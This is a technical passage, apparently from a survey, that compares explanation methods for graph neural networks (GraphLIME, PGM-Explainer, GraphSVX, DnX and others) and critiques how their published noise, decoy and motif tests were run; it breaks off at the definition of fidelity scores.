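Suppose a one-layer GNN puts a paper in class 1 if at least one linked paper contains a certain word, and ignores the paper's own words. Paper T is linked to P, Q and R. P is also linked to a more distant paper, S. The word occurs in P, Q and S.

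| Paper | Contains the word | Linked papers with the word | GNN's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | P, Q | 1 |
| P | 1 | S | 1 |
| Q | 1 | None | 0 |
| R | 0 | None | 0 |

To explain T with N = 1, GraphLIME collects these four papers. The word appears in one of the two papers with output 1 and one of the two with output 0, so its NHSIC is zero, like feature B's, and it gets no credit. Extending the neighbourhood to two hops adds S, whose output is also 1, and raises the word's NHSIC to 0.03, which is still below a penalty of 0.1. GNNExplainer's published feature mask could detect this word, because replacing its values throughout the neighbourhood can change T's prediction.

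The example is extreme, because many GNNs also give weight to a node's own features. Linked papers tend to share words, so a paper's own words can partly stand in for its neighbours' words. Omitting the neighbours' features should matter most in graphs where linked nodes differ.

Huang and colleagues mention a variant that takes more account of the graph by multiplying the similarity matrices by the adjacency matrix, so that only linked nodes count as pairs. This changes which nodes the method compares, but it still uses only each node's own features. Adding the average of each word over a node's neighbours as an extra feature would better match how a GNN works. In the example, any paper with a positive average is in class 1, so the new feature would reveal the relation.

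GraphLIME's explanations list only features, so it gives no useful explanation if the nodes have no informative ones. It also works only for node classification, because a graph classifier makes no predictions for neighbouring nodes that could be compared. Toyokuni and Yamada call the lack of structural explanations a major limitation, and their extension of GraphLIME to nodes and edges has to run the GNN on altered graphs.

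### Choosing N, K, the kernel width and the penalty

**Number of hops.** Huang and colleagues use N = 2. The number of layers in the GNN is a natural starting point, since that many hops covers the target's computation graph. A larger N provides more samples, which reduces ties and some chance matches. *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (2026) argues that GraphLIME improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ over gradient methods because it pools $n$ nodes, so four times as many nodes would double this factor. But predictions for distant nodes may depend on different features, and then the extra samples make the explanation less local.

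GraphLIME gives every collected node the same weight, including the target. Two nodes with the same N-hop neighbourhood therefore get the same coefficients for the same recorded class, even if the GNN puts them in different classes. For example, papers that link only to the same central paper all have the same 2-hop neighbourhood. The size of the computation limits N, because each feature needs a matrix with $n^2$ entries, where $n$ is the number of collected nodes. For 1,000 nodes and Cora's features, that is 1.4 billion entries without the shortcuts in the HSIC Lasso papers.

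K, the number of features shown in the explanation, affects only how much of the ranking the user sees. Huang and colleagues try values from 10 to 25 in one experiment. If the last feature shown has the same coefficient as several below it, the cut-off is arbitrary, and it is better to show all the tied features or none of them.

The kernel width has no effect on a feature that takes only two values, because normalisation cancels it. Cora's word features are therefore unaffected as long as they remain 0 and 1. The width matters for PubMed, whose features are continuous word weights, and for the predicted probabilities. A very large width makes the kernel almost linear and NHSIC approaches the squared correlation, so the method no longer detects relations such as an output that is high at both extremes of a feature. With a very small width, each node resembles only itself, so any feature with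 a different value at every node appears to depend perfectly on any output that also differs at every node.

Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues rescale each variable to a standard deviation of 1 and use a kernel width of 1. They found that changing the width had little effect on the accuracy of a classifier trained on the selected features. The selected features may still change, because correlated features can give similar accuracy. If a model returns only class labels, Yamada and colleagues recommend a delta kernel for the outputs, which is positive for two nodes in the same class and zero otherwise. In their tests, it clearly outperformed the Gaussian kernel on class labels.

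With normalised matrices, a feature can enter an empty explanation only if its NHSIC exceeds the penalty $\rho$. When the feature and output each take two values, $\rho = 0.1$ corresponds to a correlation threshold of about 0.32. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, GraphLIME selects no features. One open-source implementation uses $\rho = 0.1$ and a two-hop neighbourhood by default.

A value of $\rho$ from another paper may need converting. The 2016 version of HSIC Lasso omits the factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so it needs a penalty of 0.2 to give feature A the same coefficient of 0.9. The 2012 version does not normalise, so its penalties have no fixed equivalent. Running GraphLIME with several values of $\rho$ shows which features remain as the penalty increases. Those features have a stronger association with the predictions, though feature C would remain at every penalty where feature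 A does. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) derives a bound on how much GraphLIME's coefficients change when the input changes slightly, but stable coefficients can still credit the wrong feature.

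## Surrogates fitted to perturbed graphs

GraphLIME often has too few examples to learn from. A surrogate fitted to perturbed graphs can have as many examples as its user wants, but it learns from the GNN's responses to those altered graphs. If some of those responses differ from how the GNN treats real graphs, the surrogate's importance scores will reflect them anyway.

### A linear fit to the two-edge model

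In the latest version of the two-edge model, the score is 2 with both edges, 2 with the motif edge alone, 0 with neither and 3 with the background edge alone, a graph that never occurs in the data. A simple surrogate for this model is

$$g(m, b) = c + \beta_m m + \beta_b b$$

A least-squares fit of the surrogate to all four graphs gives each edge a coefficient equal to the average score with that edge minus the average score without it. The motif edge gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the background edge gets 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. The irrelevant edge therefore receives three times as much credit as the edge the GNN uses.

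These coefficients are also the Shapley values, which average an edge's effect over every order in which the edges could be added to an empty graph. The motif edge raises the score from 0 to 2 if it is added first and lowers it from 3 to 2 if it is added second, so its average effect is 0.5. The background edge raises the score by 3 if it is added first and doesn't change it if it is added second, so its average effect is 1.5.

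The coefficients change with the choice of graphs. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in scores that the surrogate reproduces.

| Graphs used for the fit | Motif edge | Background edge | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equally often | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| All four, with each edge kept 90% of the time | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| The three that occur | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the graphs with both edges or neither | Undetermined | Undetermined | 1 |

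Keeping each edge 90% of the time makes the altered graphs more like the original. This reduces the background edge's credit but makes the motif edge look harmful. A sample without the motif edge still has the background edge 90% of the time, and that is the graph that never occurs. As the rate approaches 100%, the motif edge's coefficient approaches −1 and the background edge's approaches 0, which are their occlusion scores.

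Fitting the surrogate to the three graphs that occur gives the right coefficients. If the only graphs that occurred had both edges or neither, any two coefficients that add up to 2 would fit perfectly, including 0 for the motif edge and 2 for the background edge. A surrogate fitted only to real graphs could not then separate the effects of the two edges, just as GraphLIME cannot separate the effects of two words that always appear together.

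A more flexible surrogate fixes the low R² on all four graphs but does not solve the problem. Adding a product term gives $2m + 3b - 3mb$, which matches all four scores exactly but gives the background edge a coefficient of 3. The surrogate describes the GNN's outputs correctly, and the error comes from including a graph that never occurs in the fit.

### PGM-Explainer's Bayesian network

PGM-Explainer, by Vu and Thai, alters node features and keeps every edge.

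1. Overwrite the features of random nodes with the mean over all nodes, and record which predictions change significantly. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times (Vu and Thai used 400 to 4,000 samples).
2. Test pairs of variables for statistical dependence, and drop the nodes that show no connection to the target prediction.
3. Search for the Bayesian network that best describes the remaining data.

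The search maximises the BIC score, which is the log-likelihood of the data minus a penalty of $\frac{\log n}{2}$ for each parameter of the network, where $n$ is the number of samples. The resulting network can show that one node matters only in combination with another, which a linear surrogate cannot. In one example, the probability that a node keeps its predicted role is 47.2%, rising to 65.8% given the state of one neighbour. These probabilities describe the altered graphs, so the first implies that the prediction survives in fewer than half of them and that the samples are not very close to the original.

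The mean is often an unrealistic replacement for a node's features. If the nodes are atoms, for example, the mean is a blend of elements. If all nodes in a graph have the same features, replacing a node's features with the mean changes nothing, so the method needs another replacement. According to Duval and Malliaros, all nodes have the same features in the standard test graph with 80 attached houses. Vu and Thai also implemented other ways to alter features.

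In node classification, each node's variable records both whether its features changed and whether the GNN's prediction for it changed. A node can therefore pass the dependence test because its prediction tends to change when the target's does, even if its own features have no effect on the target. Given enough samples, the search for a network should then remove the link between that node and the target.

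Vu and Thai prove that the dependence tests keep every variable in the target's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the target. The proof assumes that some Bayesian network exactly represents the independences among the variables in the perturbed samples. Suppose a GNN puts a graph in class 1 if two particular nodes have equal features, and they are equal in the original graph. Overwriting one node changes the prediction, but overwriting both makes them equal again. If each node is independently overwritten with 50% probability, the prediction is independent of either node alone. No Bayesian network can then represent the independences exactly, and the pairwise tests drop both nodes. Even where the assumption holds, the theorem applies only to the perturbed graphs, not to real ones.

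PGM-Explainer's best-known result comes from networks of Bitcoin traders who rate one another. The GNN classifies each account as trustworthy or not, and an account in the explanation counts as right if it rated the classified account positively. On the Bitcoin-Alpha network, Vu and Thai reported that 87.3% of the accounts in PGM-Explainer's top three were right, compared with 37.5% for GNNExplainer.

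In *Distill n' Explain*, Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023) found that this test considered only direct neighbours as candidates, although the GNN had three layers. This excluded many wrong answers in advance. When they allowed nodes up to three steps away, PGM-Explainer's precision fell from 87.3% to 67.0%, while GNNExplainer's fell only from 86.3% to 80.1%, so the ranking reversed.

### Shapley values from GraphSVX

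GraphSVX, by Duval and Malliaros, fits a weighted linear regression to random selections of the target node's features and the other nodes in its neighbourhood. For each selection, it isolates the excluded nodes and sets the excluded features to their means.

Isolating nodes can cut a distant node off from the target. To measure such a node's influence, GraphSVX restores one shortest path to the target and overwrites the features of the nodes along it. The replacement features are mean values in the paper's text, but copies of the target's own features in its pseudocode. This step raised accuracy by an average of 19% on two tree-based datasets, where distant nodes matter more.

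With $M$ nodes and features to score, a selection of $s$ of them has the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{M\,s}\binom{M-1}{s}^{-1}$$

The complete and empty selections get a nearly infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up correctly. If $M$ is 10, a selection of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a selection of five has a weight of 0.0014. The weights are symmetric, so a graph that has lost almost everything counts as much as one that has lost almost nothing. Shapley values require this symmetry, whereas a local fit would favour graphs close to the original.

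Duval and Malliaros prove that the regression gives Shapley values, assuming a linear model and independent features. The algebra needs neither assumption. If the regression includes every selection, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values of the GNN's outputs on the altered graphs. The assumptions let us interpret those outputs as average predictions given the selected features. In the two-edge model, if each edge leads to a different neighbour, GraphSVX would correctly compute 0.5 and 1.5. The Dummy axiom does not prevent the background edge from receiving credit, because that edge changes the output in one combination.

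The number of combinations doubles with each additional input, so GraphSVX tests only some of them. It combines features only while all the other nodes are isolated, and it combines nodes only while all the features are intact. The feature scores therefore mostly reflect the GNN's behaviour on the target node alone, which may differ from its behaviour when the node's neighbours are present. GraphSVX also skips features whose values are close to the mean. Most words are absent from most papers in Cora, so the explanation can leave out the absence of a word.

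The shortcuts improved accuracy on planted motifs. With its default sampler, GraphSVX scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on four synthetic datasets. When Duval and Malliaros sampled nearly every combination, which approximates the full Shapley calculation more closely, the scores fell to between 0.77 and 0.87. The default favours selections that contain very few or nearly all of the inputs, so the larger sample may have done worse because it included more half-empty graphs with misleading outputs. But the default also separates nodes from features, and the experiment does not isolate the two effects.

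Duval and Malliaros report an R² above 0.90 for all their tasks. A high R² shows that a linear model describes the GNN well on the altered graphs. It is less informative if it is calculated with the regression's weights, because the complete and empty selections then dominate. In the two-edge model, this weighted R² would be close to 1 even though the surrogate is off by 1.5 on each single-edge graph.

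### A mask on a second GNN

RelEx samples outward from the target node and includes each connected edge with a fixed probability, so every sample is a connected subgraph that contains the target. This excludes disconnected fragments, which could not affect the prediction, but still allows unrealistic graphs. In the two-edge model, for example, the background edge alone forms a connected subgraph with the target.

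Zhang and colleagues offer two versions of the mask they learn on the second GNN. One has soft weights, while the other uses Gumbel-softmax to produce values at or near 0 and 1. The soft version brings back the problem of fractional edges, because the second GNN was trained only on whole edges.

On Tree-Grid, the AUC was 0.587 with the Gumbel-softmax mask, 0.567 with GNNExplainer and 0.547 with the soft mask. This order fits the concern, but the differences are small and all three scores are close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

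RelEx can also produce several explanations for one prediction by rewarding each new mask for differing from the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues report that at least one of these masks matched the known answer in their tests. A user who does not know the answer would still have to choose among them.

### HSIC Lasso on altered graphs

StGraphLIME, Toyokuni and Yamada's extension of GraphLIME, applies HSIC Lasso to altered copies of a single graph. Each copy lacks some nodes or edges, and the method records which ones remain. It then looks for the nodes or edges whose presence is most strongly associated with the GNN's output. To explain features, it adds noise to them instead of removing them. Because it replaces GraphLIME's sample of neighbouring nodes with these copies, the method also works for graph classification.

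Changing the cases brings back the problem with the background edge. Suppose HSIC Lasso uses the two-edge model's scores and a penalty of 0.1.

| Graphs | Kernel width for the scores | Motif edge | Background edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three that occur | Any | 0.90 | 0 |
| All four | 1 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| All four | Very large | 0 | 0.37 |

A surrogate fitted only to graphs that occur gives the background edge no credit. When the fit also includes the impossible graph, the background edge gets more than half as much credit as the motif edge at a kernel width of 1. With a very wide kernel, the motif edge gets no credit.

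Toyokuni and Yamada propose two other penalties for finding connected structures. A group penalty selects sets of nodes together, such as the atoms of a chemical group. A fused penalty penalizes differences between the coefficients of linked nodes, so groups don't have to be defined in advance. The fused penalty can also spread credit from an important node to an irrelevant neighbour.

A surrogate can give a correct explanation even when it is fitted to graphs unlike the training data. In one experiment, a GNN distinguished cycles from wheels, which are cycles with a hub node connected to every other node. To explain each prediction with StGraphLIME, Toyokuni and Yamada used the original graph and 200 copies with two nodes removed. Removing two nodes always breaks the cycle, so none of the copies resembled the intact cycles and wheels in the training data. They report that StGraphLIME still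 identified the hub more accurately than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer.

A more recent method of this kind, *QGraphLIME* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025), is meant for quantum GNNs, whose outputs vary from run to run because of quantum measurement. It fits many surrogates to separate sets of altered graphs and reports how much the results vary. For ordinary GNNs too, wide variation can be a sign of too few samples. But close agreement does not rule out distribution shift. For example, repeated linear fits to all four graphs of the two-edge model would give 0.5 and 1.5 every time. Jena and colleagues note that their results are sensitive to how they alter the graphs.

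### Distilling the whole GNN

DnX, the method in *Distill n' Explain*, explains every node with a single surrogate for the whole GNN. The surrogate is a linear GNN trained by distillation, which means it is trained to reproduce the original model's class probabilities for all the nodes of the unaltered graph. Unlike STORE's stand-in GNN, it is not trained on the true labels.

Leaving out a constant, the surrogate's vector of class scores for node $i$ is a sum of contributions from the nodes within $L$ steps:

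$$Z_i = \sum_j \tilde A^L_{ij}\, X_j \Theta$$

Here $X_j$ contains the features of node $j$ and $\Theta$ the learned weights. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with a link from each node to itself, scaled by the number of links at each node. DnX optimises node weights to keep the masked class scores close to $Z_i$. The weights must add up to 1, so DnX cannot keep every node in full. The optimisation is convex, so its result does not depend on the starting point. A faster version, FastDnX, scores each node by the dot product of its contribution with the total $Z_i$.

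Pereira and colleagues prove a bound that connects the quality of the distillation to the faithfulness of an explanation. Let $\Phi$ be the original GNN, $\mathcal G'$ the target's neighbourhood or a copy with noise added to its features, and $t(\mathcal G')$ the same graph after applying the explanation. Then

$$\text{average of } \|\Phi(\mathcal G') - \Phi(t(\mathcal G'))\|_2 \ \le\ \gamma\,\|\Delta \tilde A^L\|_2 + 2\alpha$$

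The left side is the average change in the original GNN's class probabilities when the explanation masks the graph. On the right, $\Delta \tilde A^L$ is the resulting change in the target's row of $\tilde A^L$, $\gamma$ depends on the surrogate's weights and the features, and $\alpha$ is the largest distillation error.

The distillation error counts twice because the proof switches from the original GNN to the surrogate on the full graph, and back to the original GNN on the masked graph. The bound therefore requires the two models to agree on masked and noisy graphs, although distillation uses only the unaltered graph. A small error on the unaltered graph does not guarantee that $\alpha$ is small. In the two-edge model, the surrogate $2m$ matches the GNN on every graph that occurs, and would still match it if an explanation kept only the motif edge. But if an explanation keeps only the background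 edge, the surrogate gives 0 and the GNN gives 3.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Two lists of class probabilities are never more than about 1.41 apart by this measure. The constant $\gamma$ includes the norm of the feature matrix, which grows with the size of the neighbourhood. In these experiments the features encode each node's number of links, so the norm is at least 10 if 100 nodes have the same number of links.

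The surrogate predicted the same class as the tested GCNs on 86.6% to 99.9% of nodes. DnX or FastDnX had the highest explanation accuracy on four of six synthetic datasets. On Bitcoin-Alpha, with candidate accounts up to three steps away, 95.8% of DnX's top three accounts were right, compared with 81.5% for PGExplainer, the best method other than DnX and FastDnX.

Pereira and colleagues make clear that the synthetic results are weak evidence of faithfulness. The surrogate with the lowest agreement, 86.6%, still led to accuracies of about 95%. It confused different roles within the motifs but could distinguish motif nodes from background nodes, which was enough for the test. They also tried a baseline that scores each node by its entry in $\tilde A^3$. This baseline ignores the GNN, so it gives the same explanations for an untrained one, yet it scored between 90.4% and 99.9%, which would have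 put it first on all six datasets.

Like GraphLIME, DnX learns only from unaltered graphs, so it cannot separate inputs that always occur together. Pereira and colleagues do not expect unmodified DnX to work well for graph classification, because simple linear GNNs perform poorly on that task.

### Checking the cases and the fit

Before relying on a surrogate's coefficients, a user should know which graphs it was fitted to. The simplest way to find out is to save the altered graphs and inspect a sample for isolated nodes, broken molecules or feature values that never occur in real data. Knowing which explainer was used is not enough, because implementations of the same explainer may replace missing features differently.

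The surrogate's error is most informative when measured on graphs left out of the fit, without the weights used in fitting. Measuring it separately for realistic and unrealistic graphs also helps, because an overall R² of 0.9 could hide a poor fit to the few samples that resemble real data. For a surrogate of the whole GNN, such as DnX, the error at the node being explained matters more than the average over all nodes.

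Refitting the surrogate without the least realistic graphs shows how much the explanation depends on them, as in the two-edge model. Sometimes the remaining graphs no longer separate the effects of two inputs, so several sets of coefficients fit equally well. Crediting the two inputs jointly is then more accurate than reporting whichever split the solver returns.

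## Testing explainers with inputs known to be irrelevant

Researchers usually don't know which inputs a trained GNN ignores, so they can't easily tell when an explainer credits one of them. To test for this, they can add useless inputs to the data, check that the GNN ignores them, and count how often they appear in explanations. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test on GraphLIME, GNNExplainer and LIME. The results do not support the claim that learning a mask amplifies irrelevant inputs.

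### The procedure

1. Add noise features to every node before training. Draw them independently of everything else, but with the same distribution as the real features, so that they do not stand out by their scale or sparsity.
2. Train the GNN on the enlarged data.
3. Shuffle the values of each noise feature among the nodes, run the GNN again, and record how much each prediction changes. Repeat this with many shuffles.
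4. Explain a few hundred of the predictions that hardly changed.
5. Count the noise features among the top K in each explanation.
6. Compare the average with the number expected by chance.

Random noise is irrelevant to the task by construction, but a GNN may still have learned to use it. Step 3 checks whether the noise is also irrelevant to the model. Shuffling the noise is better than setting it to zero because shuffling causes no distribution shift. The noise is independent of everything else, so a shuffled graph is as likely as the original.

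If the GNN uses the noise, one remedy is to set its first-layer weights for the noise features to zero. The noise then cannot affect the GNN's output on any graph, altered or not, so any credit it receives is an error in the explanation. This also means that this version of the test cannot detect introduced evidence. Testing for that requires leaving the trained weights unchanged.

A mask learner can then explain the same predictions twice, once replacing masked features with zeros and once with shuffled values. If noise features rank highly only when zeros are used, the zeros are probably responsible. Several seeds are necessary because a single pair of runs could differ by chance.

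The number of noise features expected by chance in a list of K features is K multiplied by the noise features' share of all features. The table gives this number for lists of ten features in two published tests.

| Test | Noise features | All features | Expected in a random list of ten | Random lists with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Cora | 10 | 1,443 | 0.07 | 93% |
| Huang and colleagues, PubMed | 10 | 510 | 0.20 | 82% |
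| Duval and Malliaros, Cora | 287 | 1,720 | 1.67 | 16% |
| Duval and Malliaros, PubMed | 100 | 600 | 1.67 | 16% |

With ten noise features added to Cora, an explainer that picks features at random would almost always miss them and so appear to have filtered out the noise. Telling a good explainer from a random one requires more noise features or longer lists of selected features.

### GraphLIME's noise test

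Huang and colleagues added ten noise features to every node of Cora and PubMed. On each dataset they trained GraphSAGE, a GNN that learns how to combine a node's vector with its neighbours', and a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They then used five methods to explain the models' predictions for 200 test nodes.

| Method | How it chooses features | Noise features selected |
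|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | HSIC Lasso on real neighbours | Around 0 |
| GNNExplainer | Learned mask | Around 0 |
| LIME | Linear lasso on altered inputs | Mostly 1 to 4 |
| Greedy | Removes the most influential features until the prediction changes | Slightly fewer than LIME |
| Random | Picks features at random | About the same as LIME |

GNNExplainer, the mask learner in this test, did about as well as GraphLIME. It selected less noise than the random method did, which suggests that masking doesn't always give irrelevant features extra credit.

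LIME did badly, but the test does not show why. LIME differs from GraphLIME both in altering the inputs and in fitting a linear model, and either difference could be responsible. Huang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by fitting LIME's linear model to real neighbours and HSIC Lasso to LIME's altered inputs, but they tried neither. The greedy method, which also alters inputs but fits no surrogate, did only slightly better than LIME. Both methods selected noise, but the third method that queries the GNN on altered inputs did not.

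A more serious problem is that Huang and colleagues did not check whether the trained GNNs ignored the noise. They required a test accuracy above 80% and assumed that any model that reached it did not use the ten noise features. But a GNN can be accurate and still use irrelevant inputs, as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found with random edges. If these GNNs did use some of the noise, LIME may have been correct to list it, and the near-zero counts for GraphLIME and GNNExplainer would mean that they missed features the models used. Huang and colleagues could have tested this by shuffling the ten features and checking whether the GNNs' predictions changed.

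Huang and colleagues also do not give K, the length of the lists, for this test. It can be estimated from the random method, which selected about as many noise features as LIME. To contain one to four of the ten noise features on average, a random list would need about 144 to 577 features on Cora, or 51 to 204 on PubMed. Lists this long would make the near-zero counts impressive, but they could also favour GraphLIME, which gives most features no credit. If Huang and colleagues counted only features with positive coefficients, GraphLIME's lists would contain less noise partly because they were shorter.

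They do not describe the distribution of the noise either. This matters for GraphLIME on Cora, where a rare word can match the predictions in a small neighbourhood by chance. Noise as sparse as the real words would test for such matches, but noise that takes a different value at every node would not.

### Deciding which predictions to trust

A second experiment tested whether explanations help a user decide which predictions to trust. Huang and colleagues marked a random 30% of the features as untrustworthy and trained a GNN on all the features. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed the marked features. A simulated user then judged each prediction from its explanation.

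The table gives the F1 scores for K = 10, averaged over 100 rounds. F1 combines precision (here, the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy) and recall (the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted).

| Method | Cora, GraphSAGE | Cora, GAT | PubMed, GraphSAGE | PubMed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 95.3 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| LIME | 89.3 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
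| GNNExplainer | 77.6 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 70.8 |
| Greedy | 71.7 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Random | 40.4 | 37.1 | 21.9 | 36.2 |

GNNExplainer appears to do much worse than GraphLIME, but the simulated user applied a different rule to each. For GraphLIME and LIME, the user removed any marked features from the explanation and distrusted the prediction only if this changed the output of a separate linear model. For GNNExplainer and the other two methods, the user distrusted the prediction if the explanation contained even one marked feature.

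Huang and colleagues marked 30% of the features at random, so any list of ten, even a correct list of the ten most influential features, has only a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of avoiding every marked feature. The rule therefore penalises GNNExplainer for listing ten features, however accurate the list is.

The published scores also do not fit the rule as described. If a random list passes 2.8% of the time, the user should trust only about 2.8% of the trustworthy predictions. Even with perfect precision, F1 would be at most 5.5%, but the random method scored between 21.9% and 40.4%. With lists of 25 features, its F1 should be almost zero, but on Cora with GraphSAGE it was 36.0%. Huang and colleagues may have generated the lists or calculated the scores differently from their description. In any case, the experiment is poor evidence against mask learning.

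The comparison between GraphLIME and LIME is fairer, since both follow the same rule. GraphLIME scored higher in all 16 combinations of dataset, GNN and K, by 4.8 to 21.7 points. This is good evidence that GraphLIME is more useful than LIME for this task, but it again doesn't show whether LIME's lower scores come from its altered inputs or its linear model. Part of each score also depends on the separate linear model.

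### Choosing the better of two models

In their third experiment, Huang and colleagues again added ten noise features, this time to represent spurious relations that a GNN might learn. They trained pairs of GNNs whose test accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. For each pair, a simulated user looked at 5 to 30 explanations and chose the GNN whose explanations contained fewer noise features.

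GraphLIME identified the more accurate GNN more often than LIME or GNNExplainer, which did only slightly better than guessing. GNNExplainer's result may be due to ties. It selected almost no noise features in the first experiment, and if it selects none for either GNN, the user has no basis for choosing between them. A tie would be a failure of the explainer only if the less accurate GNN relied more on the noise. Huang and colleagues don't report checking whether it did, and the two GNNs could differ in accuracy for some other reason.

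### A later test with more noise

To evaluate GraphSVX, Duval and Malliaros ran a similar test with much more noise, which made up a sixth of all features. They matched the noise to the real data, so in Cora each noise feature was 1 at about 1.3% of nodes and 0 elsewhere, much like the feature for a real word. They explained 50 test nodes per dataset and compared GraphSVX with GNNExplainer, GraphLIME, LIME, the greedy and random methods, and SHAP, a general method for estimating Shapley values.

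GraphSVX selected almost no noise features, and generally fewer than the other methods. Like LIME, it alters the inputs and fits a linear model to the results, so that combination doesn't necessarily lead an explainer to credit noise. LIME's poor result in the earlier test may be due to details such as how it samples or weights its altered inputs. Duval and Malliaros published smoothed plots without a count for each method, so the test doesn't precisely compare GraphLIME and GNNExplainer.

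The setup may have favoured GraphSVX. Duval and Malliaros found that the amount of noise and the length of the lists significantly affected the results, although the effect was consistent across methods. They chose a setting with enough noise to separate good explainers from bad ones. They also describe a variant of GraphSVX that changes a feature throughout the target's neighbourhood rather than only at the target, and report that it makes noise easier to spot in this test.

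A second version of the test used noise nodes instead of noise features, adding 541 nodes with random features and random links to Cora. GraphSVX selected almost none of them, and GNNExplainer did nearly as well. The test could not include GraphLIME, LIME and SHAP because they do not rank nodes.

The noise nodes were meant to have about as many links as the existing nodes. But if each noise node had a 0.3% chance of a link to each of the 2,708 papers, as the description suggests, it would have about eight links, twice the average for a paper in Cora. An explainer might then be able to tell noise nodes from papers by their number of links alone.

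Duval and Malliaros say they verified that the GNNs did not use the noise, but they describe only a check of the GAT's attention weights, which averaged 0.11 for noise nodes and 0.15 for the others. The GAT therefore gave noise nodes almost three quarters as much weight as real papers, so the weights do not suggest that it ignored them. Attention weights are also hard to compare across nodes, because a node's weights add up to 1 and so tend to be smaller when it has more neighbours. A better check would give the noise nodes new random features and links and see whether the predictions change. The attention weights also don't show whether the GAT used the noise features, which were the subject of the main test.

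The GCN's test accuracy barely changed when Duval and Malliaros added the noise features. It stayed at 86% on Cora and fell from 88% to 86% on PubMed. The model therefore probably did not rely heavily on the noise, but the noise could still have slightly affected individual predictions.

A public reimplementation of the method by Huang and colleagues repeats their noise test with ten random features and also presents its results as plots. It could be used to rerun the test with a shuffling check, longer lists or more noise. Not all newer benchmarks include local surrogates; the one in *NICE* does not.

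### Decoy edges that the GNN does use

An explainer can avoid crediting noise and still miss the inputs that matter. *BAGEL* tests for such misses by adding edges that change the GNN's predictions.

1. Find nodes that the GNN misclassifies.
2. Connect each of them to ten training nodes that share its true label. These new edges are the decoys.
3. Retrain the GNN and keep the nodes that it now classifies correctly.
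4. Explain those predictions and count how many of the ten decoys the explainer finds.

On Cora, adding the decoys corrected the predictions for 79 of the 88 nodes that a GCN had misclassified. This is much better evidence than test accuracy that the GNN uses the planted inputs. But the evidence applies to the decoys as a group. A GNN might need only five of the ten edges, and an explainer that listed just those five would appear to have missed half.

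GNNExplainer's top 20 nodes for the GCN on Cora included 84% of the decoys, compared with 46% for a gradient method and 22% for PGM-Explainer, the Bayesian-network surrogate. On Citeseer, another citation network, GNNExplainer included 94% of the decoys and PGM-Explainer included 34%.

The 22% figure is close to chance. With a looser cut-off, GNNExplainer's lists for the same GCN averaged 108 nodes, so there were at least that many candidates. A random choice of 20 from 108 would contain about 19% of the decoys.

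These results favour a mask learner over a surrogate, but they do not measure how often either credits irrelevant inputs, because a list of 20 nodes must contain at least ten that are not decoys, and the GNN may use some of those as well. GraphLIME, which lists only features, was not tested.

### Why recovering a planted motif is weaker evidence

In a test with planted motifs, the motif determines the label, but the GNN may have learned to recognise only part of it. In BA-2motifs, for example, the house motif contains a triangle (its roof) and the five-node cycle does not, so a GNN could tell them apart using only the triangle's three edges. An explainer that correctly identified those edges would score lower for missing the other three of the house's six edges.

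Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, looked for this problem in the standard node-classification test with 80 houses. They ran a GCN on different parts of the house around a "shoulder" node, where the roof meets the wall. The GCN nearly always predicted the right class from the whole house, but it also did so from the triangle alone and from the square alone, with similar uncertainty. On average, it was also slightly more certain about shoulder nodes given their whole neighbourhood (entropy 0.93) than given only the house (0.96).

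Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest searching for the small motif that gives the most certain correct prediction and treating it as the correct explanation for that GNN. This would adapt the test to the model, but it relies on running the GNN on isolated fragments, which are unlike its training data. The search could select a fragment because of evidence introduced by isolating it, and explainers would then score well on the benchmark for making the same mistake. For the same reason, the finding that a triangle is sufficient does not prove that the GNN relies on it in whole graphs.

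Motif tests are usually scored by AUC, which can also hide misplaced credit. Suppose a neighbourhood has 200 edges, six of which form a house, and an explainer ranks six background edges first, the six house edges next, and the rest below. The AUC is still 0.97, because each house edge outranks 188 of the 194 background edges. But a user who is shown the top six edges sees only background edges.

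Himmelhuber and colleagues found a large gap of this kind for GNNExplainer. For shoulder nodes, its ordinary AUC was 0.98, but its area under the precision–recall curve was only 0.51. The precision–recall measure depends much more on whether the highest-ranked edges belong to the motif, so it is more informative when motif edges are rare.

Good results on planted motifs may not carry over to real data either. Amara, Ying and colleagues note in *GraphFramEx* that most papers introducing a new explainer rank the methods differently on the standard synthetic datasets than on real ones. In their comparison, personalised PageRank did best on the synthetic datasets, while gradient-based methods did better on graphs with a more complex structure. Personalised PageRank scores nodes by how easily a random walk from the target reaches them, without using the GNN. It can do well when the correct explanation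 is just the edges nearest the target, as Pereira and colleagues' baseline also did.

A motif test is more informative when combined with a check similar to shuffling noise features. In BA-2motifs, a researcher can keep a graph's motif, replace its random base with a new one from the same generator, and run the GNN again. If the prediction barely changes over many replacements, the details of the base have little effect on it, and an explainer that ranks particular base edges above the motif is wrong about the model. If the prediction does change, the GNN is using the base, and the explainer may be right to credit those edges. This check is harder to apply to molecules, because replacing everything outside a labelled chemical group can produce an impossible molecule.

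## Checking an explanation when the right answer is unknown

Tests with planted noise or motifs need specially prepared data. A user checking the explanation of a real prediction has no list of correct edges to compare it with. The usual check is to remove the explanation from the graph, or remove everything else, and run the GNN again. Researchers call the results fidelity scores. These scores have the same weakness as many explainers, because both rely on the GNN's response to altered graphs.

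### Fidelity in the two-edge model

Let $f(G)$ be the GNN's output for the predicted class on the whole graph, and $S$ the explanation. The two fidelity scores are

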